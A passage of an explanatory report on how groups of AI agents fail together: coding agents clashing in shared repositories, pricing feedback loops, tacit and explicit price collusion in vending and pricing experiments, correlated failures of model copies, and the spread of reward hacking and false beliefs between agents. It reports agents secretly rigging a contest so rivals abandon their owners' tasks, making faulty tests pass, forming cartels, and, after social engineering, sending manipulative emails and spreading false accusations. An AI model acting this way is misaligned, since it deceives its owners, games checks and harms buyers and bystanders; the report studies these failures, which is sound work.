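In many of the truces, agents apologised in written notes, removed their malicious code and asked a person to step in. This was sensible because only the owners can decide which language they want. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version performed best. In one contest, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave up their assigned tasks without their owners knowing. This still fits Anthropic's definition of a truce.

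Every run used copies of a single model, so the results don't show what happens when a model that tends to make truces runs alongside one that doesn't. The agents also had enough permissions on the shared machine to lock each other out, which an owner doesn't have to grant.

### Coding agents in one repository

Most collisions in shared code are less dramatic. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in 2,807 repositories. A pull request is a proposed change that waits for someone to merge it into the main code. In 40.2% of the repositories, at least two of these requests were open at the same time.

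Xu and colleagues then tried merging a sample of overlapping pairs with Git, the standard version-control program. Git found conflicts in 19.8% of pairs from the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex, and in 41.7% of pairs from different products. Mixed pairs made up only 0.5% of all overlaps, and projects that use several products may differ from the rest in other ways.

Git does not detect every conflict between agents' changes. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes changes that merge cleanly and then fail. In one example, an agent makes a program store recent prices and refresh them whenever the existing update function runs. Another agent adds a way to change many prices at once directly in the database, which bypasses that function. Each change works alone, but with both in place the program returns the old price of 100 for an item that now costs 80.

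Xia and colleagues built tasks to provoke such failures, which occurred in 105 of 108 runs. When agents redid pairs of real, reviewed changes to Django, a popular web framework, only one of 834 runs failed this way. Neither figure shows how often agents collide before anyone checks their work, because the first set of tasks was designed to cause failures and review may already have made the Django changes compatible.

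Larger groups can avoid conflicts by barely working together. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game in a shared repository for 12 hours. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 worked heavily on shared files and still merged most of its changes. The games were poor in every case, even when the agents merged most of their changes.

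### How much it helps to tell agents about each other

Knowing that another agent exists helps very little. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave two coding agents separate requests for the same program. Some pairs clashed because the obvious solutions needed incompatible edits to the same code, although one solution could satisfy both requests. Other pairs were linked, meaning the two pieces of code had to work with each other. The table gives the share of pairs for which Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

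| Arrangement | Clashing requests | Linked requests |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, told that another agent exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, able to send messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, told to announce and agree on changes | 22% | 71% |
| Two at once, with messages and the other's request in full | 56% | 83% |
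| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |

The rise from 16% to 26% could be chance, and in tests with three open-weight models, awareness made no difference on clashing requests. The main problem was that neither agent knew what the other had been asked to do. Once each agent had the other's request word for word, the pair did nearly as well as a single agent.

Agents often failed even when they had good information. Some pairs agreed on a sound design but failed because each agent left the merging to the other. When agents worked in turn, letting them see the history of earlier edits raised the share of handovers in which an agent overwrote its predecessor's work from 15% to 30%. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook the earlier edits for failed attempts at their own task.

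*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had found a similar pattern with two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Letting agents message each other reduced merge conflicts but didn't raise the success rate. The agents agreed on who would edit which lines, but not always on what the code should do. In a small test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four.

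Agents avoid conflicts much more reliably when they get detailed instructions before starting work than when they get a vague warning. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, Muku (2026) had one agent change an invoice field from dollars to cents while another wrote code that used the old field. With Opus 4.8, the merged program failed in all 15 runs without coordination, and it failed just as often when the second agent was warned only that a teammate might be editing the file. When a planner told the second agent beforehand exactly what would change and set the order of merging, all 15 runs succeeded. The plan was both earlier and more specific than the warning, so we can't tell from this test which mattered more. Specific information does help on its own, since an exact description of the other change prevented the failure in 82% of runs on tasks built by Xia and colleagues.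 However, they wrote that description from a finished change, which agents working in parallel wouldn't have.

A shared log of who is doing what can prevent duplicate work. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, reports that such a log cut the share of work that repeated a teammate's task from 78% to 0%. Cursor instead told its workers nothing about each other. In its final design, planning agents hand out narrow tasks, and each worker has its own copy of the code and reports only to its planner. The system peaked at about 1,000 saved changes an hour, and Lin accepted that some changes would collide and need fixing later.

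Cursor's planner and shared set of tasks both depend on one organisation running all the agents. Agents with different owners have no common planner, and Mediratta and colleagues argue that a central one would become a bottleneck with thousands of owners. Taking turns doesn't scale either, since the last of 100 agents would have to wait for 99 others. Agents with different owners can still message each other directly, but they can use those messages for purposes other than avoiding collisions. In Anthropic's market experiments, sellers with a private channel began colluding on prices almost at once.

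## Feedback loops between agents that react to each other

Agents can influence each other without exchanging messages. When several agents watch the same price, queue or stock figure, they form a feedback loop: each one's action changes the figure, and the others' responses alter what the first agent sees on its next turn. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, every extra request made the queue more crowded, which gave each agent a reason to send more requests. Unlike a lost update, which does its damage once, a feedback loop can repeat and enlarge the damage on every turn, even if each agent follows a rule that looks cautious.

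### Twenty-five careful agents

Suppose a warehouse should hold 10,000 units of a product and is 100 short. An agent checks the stock and orders 10% of whatever is missing, which is 10 units. Once they arrive, it checks again, finds 90 missing and orders 9. If it finds a surplus, it sends back 10% of that. After 22 checks the shortfall is below 10 units. An owner who tested this agent alone would find it slow but safe.

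Suppose N agents follow the same rule for the same warehouse. They all read the stock at the same time, and all their orders arrive before the next reading. Together they correct N times 10% of the error, so each round multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1N. The table shows how the shortfall of 100 changes.

| Agents | Multiplier per round | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
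| 1 | 0.9 | 90 short | 81 short | 73 short |
| 10 | 0 | correct | correct | correct |
| 15 | −0.5 | 50 over | 25 short | 13 over |
| 20 | −1 | 100 over | 100 short | 100 over |
| 25 | −1.5 | 150 over | 225 short | 338 over |

Ten agents happen to correct the error exactly. Fifteen overshoot, but the stock eventually settles. With 20, the stock alternates forever between a shortage and a surplus of 100, and with 25, the swings grow by half each round. By the twelfth round, the calculated shortfall is larger than the warehouse's target stock, although the original error was 1%.

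Every agent read the stock and calculated correctly, so a more accurate model would order the same amounts. The error shrinks only if the corrections that all the agents make between one reading and the next add up to less than 200% of it. Having some agents correct 15% of the error and others 5% changes nothing if the total stays the same. Twenty-five agents could fix the error in one round if each corrected 4%, but choosing that percentage requires knowing how many agents there are.

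Better timing solves the problem without that knowledge. If the 25 agents act one after another, and each reads the stock after the previous order has arrived, each multiplies the error by 0.9. After all 25 have acted, 0.9^25 of the error is left, or about 7%, and the stock has never overshot. This works for any number of agents. They could also act in five groups of five, which would halve the error at each step and leave about 3%. With this rule, the error fails to shrink only when 20 or more agents act on the same reading.

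If agents that restock a warehouse all wake at the same moment every half hour, they will all act on the same stock figure. Spacing 25 agents evenly puts their wake-ups 72 seconds apart, which is enough if each order shows up in the stock figure within that time. But if the figure changes only on delivery, two days later, every agent will see the same 100-unit shortage at each of its 96 wake-ups. If each agent orders 10 units every time, together they will order 24,000, and even a single agent would order 960. The warehouse should therefore publish a stock figure that includes orders on the way, because even a one-second-old reading is out of date if it leaves out what other agents have already ordered.

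In the model, agents never change their rule. An agent built on a language model might respond to a surplus, when it had predicted a shortage, by holding back for a round, which would dampen the feedback. It might also treat its last correction as too weak and double the next one. We can't work out from the arithmetic which response is more likely.

### Two booksellers and a $23.7 million price

Some feedback loops persist even when agents take turns and act on fresh readings. In April 2011, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new copies, and the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes how he repeatedly reloaded the page and worked out the two rules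 behind the prices.

Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, making its copy slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each daily cycle therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or 1.2684, an increase of about 27%. Under this rule, bordeebook's copy cost about $2.2 million on the first day, and ten cycles raised it to the $23,698,655.93 that Eisen saw at the peak on 18 April. Starting from an ordinary price of about $135, the two programs would have needed 51 cycles, or roughly seven weeks, to reach that peak.

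Each rule made commercial sense. Slightly undercutting a rival is normal. Eisen's preferred explanation for the higher price is that bordeebook did not own the book. Bordeebook had much better customer ratings than profnath, so some buyers might pay more to buy from it. If one did, bordeebook could buy profnath's copy and resell it at a profit.

Both programs read up-to-date prices and acted in turn, as the warehouse agents should have done. The price still kept rising because each rule depended only on the other seller's price. The warehouse agents at least had a target of 10,000 units to return to, whereas neither the book's cost nor the absence of buyers affected these prices. If bordeebook had asked for only 1.001 times profnath's price, each cycle would have multiplied the prices by 0.9993, and they would have fallen very slowly. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing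 on Amazon* (2011), the loop ended because profnath noticed. Its price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook soon followed with $134.97, again 1.2706 times as much.

Nobody seems to have lost money. A language model would probably detect that a million-dollar price for a textbook is a mistake, but a loop that moved a price from $40 to $55 would be harder to detect because $55 is a believable price. Even an agent that detects a loop may leave it running.

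### Two agents told to keep replying

The fourth case in *Agents of Chaos* began when two of the OpenClaw agents, Ash and Flux, seemed to be answering each other endlessly. Their owner panicked and took Flux down. It turned out that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages to write more. Shapira and colleagues then tried to create a real loop, using instructions from a researcher who did not own the agents.

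Their first attempt failed. Told to keep checking its files until nothing changed, Ash waited about three minutes and stopped. The researcher then asked it to record the time of each check in a file and to watch that same file for signs that it was out of date, so that each check would change the file. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the set-up was complete. Asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later, but it left both scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

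In the third attempt, the two agents were supposed to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy. Ash identified the error precisely but did nothing about it. Flux sorted out the confusion after about six minutes and ended the conversation.

The last attempt worked. The researcher told each agent to answer every message from the other with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange went on for at least nine days and had used about 60,000 tokens when Shapira and colleagues wrote up the case. A single heartbeat with a full conversation history can use more than that. But the agents also designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had asked for, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. That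 job would have kept using resources even if the conversation had stopped.

The instruction practically required a loop, so the case is weak evidence of how often such loops start by themselves. Shapira and colleagues cite Cemri and colleagues, who found circular exchanges in seven frameworks for running several agents together, so deliberate provocation isn't always necessary. The instruction in this case had no stopping point, and neither agent added one.

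The loop between two agents stayed cheap to run because each message produced exactly one reply, so the number of messages per round never grew. If a third agent joins and each agent answers every message from the other two, one message draws two replies, those draw four, and the tenth round contains 1,024 messages. An owner who has watched two agents chat harmlessly for a week could therefore set off exponential growth by adding one more.

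### Selling that caused more selling

On 6 May 2010, a feedback loop between trading programs contributed to a US stock market crash that lasted only minutes. None of the programs used a language model. The main account is a September 2010 report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

At 2:32 p.m., with traders already nervous, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. Tying sales to volume is usually cautious, because it slows a large seller when few people are trading. But high-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another within seconds. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000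 contracts but increased their own holdings by only about 200. This reselling counted as volume, so the program sold faster even though there were few real buyers.

Under this rule, the loop sustains itself if each contract the program sells leads to more than about 11 contracts of further trading in the next minute. With 12 contracts of further trading, the program's 9% share is 1.08 contracts, slightly more than it sold before. With 10, the next sale is only 0.9 contracts, and the loop dies away. The program had no way to separate purchases by new buyers from its own contracts changing hands again.

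At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day, or about 9%. At 2:45:28, the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices then began to recover, and most shares were back near their earlier levels by about 3 p.m. Economists still dispute how much the loop contributed to the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded in a later study that the high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. US prosecutors partly blamed a London trader who placed large orders he meant to cancel.

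### Shopping agents and the sellers who watch them

Similar loops could appear in ordinary shops once agents do the buying. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a general pattern in which many agents act independently on the same market price or reputation score, and each action becomes part of the signal the next agent reads.

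In a hypothetical example of such a loop, two online shops sell the same kettle, shop A for $100 and shop B for $101. Every day, 1,000 shopping agents look for the lowest price, so on the first day they all order from A. Each shop has a pricing agent that raises the price by 5% after a day with more than 600 orders and cuts it by 5% after a day with fewer than 400. On the second day A charges $105 and B about $96, so all 1,000 orders go to B. On the third day A charges $99.75 and B about $100.75, so the orders return to A, and each shop now needs 1,000 kettles one day and none the next.

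A thousand people would act less uniformly than the shopping agents, because some have an account with one shop and others don't bother to compare. If they split 550 to 450, neither pricing agent would change its price. Shopping agents that always pick the cheapest offer would move together even over a difference of one cent, so smaller price steps would have a limited effect. To avoid this, the shopping agents would have to treat nearly equal prices as equal and choose between the shops at random.

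This example is hypothetical, and there is little evidence so far of market loops among shopping agents. The studies that Reid and colleagues cite alongside the pattern are about malicious tools and poisoned data. But the necessary capabilities now exist. OpenAI's dots can watch prices for their owners, and Reid and colleagues note that since January 2026 holders of some Australian bank cards have been able to let an agent complete a purchase.

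### High prices that nobody agreed on

Unlike the loops described so far, which oscillate, grow or continue without purpose, a loop between pricing agents can settle at a stable price that is bad for buyers. Economists call this tacit collusion. Rivals keep prices high without any agreement because each expects the others to respond to a price cut.

Suppose two sellers buy a product for $10 each and share 100 customers willing to pay up to $20. If both charge $20, each serves 50 customers and makes a profit of $500 a round. If one drops its price to $19.99, it wins all 100 customers and makes $999. But if its rival responds and both end up at $11, each makes only $50 a round. That is $450 less than before, so the one-off gain of $499 is gone within two rounds. A seller that looks a few rounds ahead therefore keeps its price at $20.

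The arrangement depends on the rival reacting quickly. If the rival checked prices only once a month, an agent that undercut it could gain a month of extra sales before the rival responded. A rival that checks every half hour removes that opportunity. Fast pricing, which an owner would normally consider good work, therefore makes price cuts less attractive for everyone.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2020 with simple learning programs that were given no knowledge of markets and could not communicate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds of trial and error, the programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over normal competition. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, a punishment nobody had programmed, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

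Real shops can't experiment for as long as this training took, so there was reason to doubt that real sellers would ever see the effect. Language models removed that obstacle. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported in 2024 that pairs of pricing agents running on GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, although their instructions never mentioned collusion. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went. An owner could therefore raise prices across a whole market without meaning to, by including a phrase about long-term profit.

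Anthropic used newer models and more sellers in its experiments. It placed between three and eight agents in a Bertrand game, a standard model in which rivals offer the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. All the agents had the same wholesale price of 10, and each had to maximise its own profit. In theory, such sellers undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, one pointed out in the first round that a price war would only reduce everyone's profit margin, and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

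Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and reports that the agents still colluded by using a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny. Sellers in fierce competition also end up at identical prices, just above cost, so matching is collusion only if the price stays well above the competitive level, as it did in the two earlier studies. Anthropic does not say how high the matched prices were, which makes its evidence weaker.

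### A year of competing vending machines

Agents can do more in Vending-Bench Arena than in a pricing game. In this version of Andon Labs' simulation, each agent starts with $500, and all the vending machines are at the same location. Agents can email and trade with each other, but Andon Labs scores each one only on its own final balance.

In a July 2026 run, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 operated competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street. They knew that the others were AI models but saw only human pseudonyms. They could also send reports to a "management" address, which always replied that it might or might not act on them. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and immediately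 cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed.

Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. It sent GPT-5.6 Sol an angry email but didn't report the move, because it considered it competitive, not fraudulent. Opus 5 then matched the price of $2.14, and GPT-5.6 Sol complained to management and demanded a fine or disqualification.

By undercutting, GPT-5.6 Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin in exchange for all of its rival's water sales. That temptation is the usual argument that cartels are unstable, and here the agreement did break down. But once Opus 5 had matched the cut, buyers were paying one cent less than the cartel had planned. For customers, a cartel that falls apart by a cent is nearly as expensive as one that holds. (The article doesn't follow the price any further, and a 64-cent margin may be reasonable for a vending machine.)

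Vending Times reported $11,182 for Opus 5. According to Andon Labs, that figure is the average of the model's solo runs, so it can be compared with other solo scores but doesn't measure the profits from collusion.

Models vary greatly in how readily they form cartels, and newer models haven't always been less prone to it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found in May that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models. In June, Andon Labs ran Claude Fable 5 against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and only Fable 5 started price collusion. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. In September, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took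 part.

None of the three models in the September test colluded. In four games against each other, they ended with average balances of $10,530, $8,094 and $7,930. Each earned less than it had when running alone, and their combined earnings were 22% lower. Competition should have roughly this effect, though the agents were also sharing the customers of a single location.

These results suggest that developers can train a model not to join cartels, but an email proposing a minimum price is the easy case. A model that refuses every such proposal can still watch its rivals' prices, match them and never go lower. Competition law in the United States and the European Union has the same gap, because it mostly prohibits agreements and lets sellers adapt to public prices.

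### Whether markets full of people do the same

The mechanisms behind all these problems also operate without AI. Investors sell because others are selling, and petrol station owners on the same road watch each other's prices. The programs of 2010 and 2011 followed simple fixed rules. The warehouse arithmetic is the same whether a person or a program places the orders.

Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations around 2017, when pricing software became widely available there. Stations that appeared to have adopted it increased their margins only if they had competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only when both had adopted it. The researchers had to infer adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, so some stations may be in the wrong group, and the size of the effect is less certain. Still, the software seems to have raised margins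 even in markets where people had been watching each other's prices for decades. Agents also make constant repricing affordable for sellers who could never have employed someone to do it.

Differences between agents should dampen some loops. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less uniformly than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and run on different companies' models. It still expects them to act more alike than people would. But the benefit depends on what differs. In the warehouse, varying the agents' timing solves the problem, but varying how strongly they correct doesn't help at all. In the kettle market, shopping agents with different preferences would be enough. In the July vending contest, models from three companies still agreed on a minimum price within days of meeting.

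Automatic halts, the other usual answer, suit loops that make a number change too fast. A ceiling of $1,000 would have stopped the two booksellers at about the ninth cycle. Reid and colleagues propose similar limits on how often agents act and how much they spend, but admit that the right thresholds are hard to find. Someone must also have the power to impose a halt, as the futures exchange does, and no one has that power over shops spread across the web. Halts also wouldn't stop tacit collusion. Two agents that hold a $10 product at $20 for a year never trigger a limit on price changes, and a regulator who wanted to intervene would first have to work out what the price would have been under competition.

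## How behaviour spreads between agents, and why copies fail together

When many agents misbehave at once, either the behaviour passed from agent to agent, or the agents share a model, an instruction or a web page that led each of them to it. For example, two pricing agents that both charge $20 may be watching each other's prices. They may also be copies of one model that reached the same price separately, and then hiding their prices from each other would change nothing. Cutting the links between agents helps when they imitate each other, but fixing a shared flaw requires using a mix of models or correcting whatever the agents all read.

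### One flaw in a thousand agents

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, about 10 fail each day, and the number is rarely below 4 or above 17. If they are exact copies facing the same input, all 1,000 fail on about one day in 100, and none fail on the other days. The average is 10 failures a day in both cases.

If the support staff can repair 30 failures a day, independent agents will overwhelm them less than once in 30,000 years, while identical agents will do so about once every 100 days. Identical agents also look safer in a trial, because 55% of their 60-day trials would end without a failure.

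Most real groups lie in between, but a little correlation is enough to cause trouble. Suppose one tenth of each agent's risk comes from a shared cause and the rest is independent. The average stays at about 10 failures a day, but the whole group fails together about once every 1,000 days. Adding more copies to the trial wouldn't reveal these group failures sooner.

Anthropic found that copies of its models behave alike even when they have a huge range of options. In an early version of its game-building experiment, 30 agents started together, and 18 of them created a code branch called "mvp-game-loop". Given no guidance on subject, agents in a writing workshop repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another swarm, each agent had to create something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler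 that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects hit similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

This similarity weakens any safeguard that relies on a second opinion. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors will let only 1% past both of them if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same errors. Shapira and colleagues describe such a pair in the fifteenth case of *Agents of Chaos*. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor controlled the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected this, and one called their agreement "good redundancy". But both had confirmed their view by asking that same Discord account, and an impostor would have given the same answer.

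Copies don't always agree, though. When another researcher asked Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. The two later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, and Doug warned that the request looked like social engineering. Mira then adopted Doug's caution and said it would stop accepting such requests from the researcher.

### When one adopter produces more than one other

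Let R be the average number of agents that pick up a behaviour directly from one agent that already has it. If each agent with the behaviour reaches k others, and each of those adopts it with probability p, then R = k × p. For example, if each reaches six others, and each of those has a 20% chance of adopting the behaviour, R is 1.2.

If R is 0.8, one adopter leads to 0.8 new ones on average, those lead to 0.64, and so on. The behaviour dies out after reaching an average of five agents, including the first. If R is 1.2, the tenth round adds about 6 adopters and the thirtieth about 237. Growth slows once many agents have adopted the behaviour, because adopters then meet fewer agents that haven't. When half the population has it, an R of 1.2 falls to 0.6.

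When R is close to 1, a modest safeguard can have a large effect. Reducing the chance of adoption by a quarter would lower R from 1.2 to 0.9, and each outbreak would then end after about ten adopters on average. Small groups are a poor test, however, because a behaviour with an R of 1.2 looks nearly the same as one with an R of 0.8 when only six agents are present.

### A cheat in the shared record

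The most detailed evidence of copying comes from Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a task scored as done in a way its setter did not intend. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on six frontier models, fixing the design and analysis before each one. About 80% of the agents ran on one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

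Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests had the wrong expected answer, so every correct solution failed that test. Agents were not allowed to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and had to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Honest agents submitted correct code that failed the test or reported the problem, while cheating agents made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

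In Experiment 1, agents worked alone. When they saw only the task, 7% cheated. When they also saw a working cheat with no author named, 20% did, and presenting it as a teammate's accepted work made no difference. In Experiment 2, teams of 4 and 16 agents worked for three rounds with a file that listed their teammates' previous submissions. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Later, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

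The contrast between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of copying. In Experiment 2 the agents themselves determined which teams had a cheat on file, so those teams may have been working on problems that were more tempting to cheat on. Experiment 16 avoids this difficulty because Vaid planted the records and varied only the number of accepted cheats.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
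|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still large, and most of it comes from the first cheat. In Experiment 15, Vaid found that every OpenAI model and two small open-weight models cheated more when they saw an accepted cheat than when they worked alone. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases with a cheat on file. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since Hu and colleagues found that the earlier Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

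Experiment 4 varied the apparent author of the cheating code. All 84 agents cheated when the code appeared as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 cheated when the same code appeared as their own earlier attempt. An example therefore influences agents even when it doesn't appear to come from a teammate.

### Why rejecting the cheat did not stop it

Agents can copy a cheat even after a reviewer has rejected it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat copied it, even though it was nearly always labelled "rejected". In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

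Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat either acts as permission or supplies a method, and the results support both explanations. Permission matters, because the sentence about acceptance made 30 of 68 lone agents cheat without any example to copy. But even a rejected cheat gives an agent code that passes a test every honest solution fails. If the method is part of the problem, deleting rejected cheats from the record should help more than labelling them, though Vaid has not tested this.

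How well a warning worked depended on its timing. After an honest teammate's warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't label the cheat as accepted, and 82% cheated if it did. A warning placed in the record itself, above the honest agent's code, had almost no effect.

Cheating also carried over to new tasks. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on a second problem with an empty record, against 32% of those that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This is fairly good news for agents that start with little history, although notes that described the cheat as normal practice might do more harm.

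### Copying in networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether one agent's cheating could spread. Each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On the first of two problems, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent. When they posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

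However, the planted cheater can't have caused most of the early cheating. In a network with 191 live agents, 11% is about 21 cheaters, but only six agents could see the planted cheat in that first round, so at least 15 must have started without a cheating neighbour. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did with an empty record, which suggests that seeing failures led some agents to cheat. Neighbours who saw the same failures had the same reason to cheat, so some may have reacted to those failures and not to each other.

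On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a behaviour that spreads widely on one task may not spread at all on another. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Vaid also holds equity in a start-up that builds simulations of companies staffed by agents.

### Trusting a liar, and following the majority

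Agents can also pass on false beliefs. In one Anthropic test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest reports, but nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. As the scout lied more often, accuracy on the routing task fell to 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5.

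More suspicion only partly solves the problem, because an agent that distrusts claims made by only one agent will resist the lying scout but may also ignore the one colleague who knows something important. In another experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and facts known to only one agent favoured the better one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent given all the facts was nearly always right.

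Groups of agents can settle on a norm that nobody set out to spread. In 2025, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had pairs of language-model agents choose names from a list and rewarded them for matching. Whole groups came to use one name without any central announcement. Some names won more often than others even when individual agents had shown no preference.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, worked out when a group will hold an opinion that its members would not otherwise choose. In groups of 50, one agent at a time saw everyone's current opinion and stated its own, with no memory of earlier rounds. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent chose opinion A mostly followed one formula:

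P = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

Here m runs from −1, when everyone holds B, to 1, when everyone holds A. The pull of the majority is β, the model's own leaning towards A is h, and tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. With the illustrative values β = 1.5 and h = 0.1, an agent in an evenly split group picks A 57% of the time. But if 88% of the group already holds B, an agent picks B about 88% of the time, so the group stays where it is. If h is 0.2 instead, an agent in an evenly split group picks A 65% of the time, and the group can no longer get stuck on B.

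With Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, over 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck. Adding 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 changed its opinion on one question about gender, and the change lasted after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents could not change the group's opinion permanently. De Marzo and colleagues warn about "small numbers of adversarial agents", but 35 is a large number to add to a group of 50. Strong conformity also protects a group from a lone deviant, since one agent in 50 hardly moves the majority.

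### Knowledge, a planted rulebook and a false alarm

Three cases in *Agents of Chaos* involve agents that pass things on in a live setting. In the ninth case, a researcher asked one agent, Doug, to teach another, Mira, how to download research papers. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the paper archive blocked it. Mira reported the problems, and Doug suggested another web address, which worked. Mira tested each suggestion before relying on it, which would also have exposed some bad advice.

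In the tenth case, a researcher who didn't own Ash persuaded it to write a "constitution" with him for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the text. He added "holidays" with special rules. On one of them, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down and sent Flux a manipulative email. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and when asked to enforce the list, Ash removed them from the server. Ash later shared the link with another agent, Jarvis, and explained the rules without being told to.

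Shapira and colleagues don't describe Jarvis obeying the constitution, so the case shows one step of transmission, not wider spread. But copying a link is riskier than copying a rule, because agents that follow the same document share a flaw. Whoever edits the document can change the behaviour of all of them at once.

In the eleventh case, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner and invented an emergency about a dangerous man. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list and tried to post it on Moltbook, but couldn't because of an unrelated suspension. Within minutes, several recipients wrote to ask the researcher what was going on. An agent can spread a false claim to very many people at once, but this one seems to have stopped spreading when people questioned it.

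### Mixed company in a simulated town

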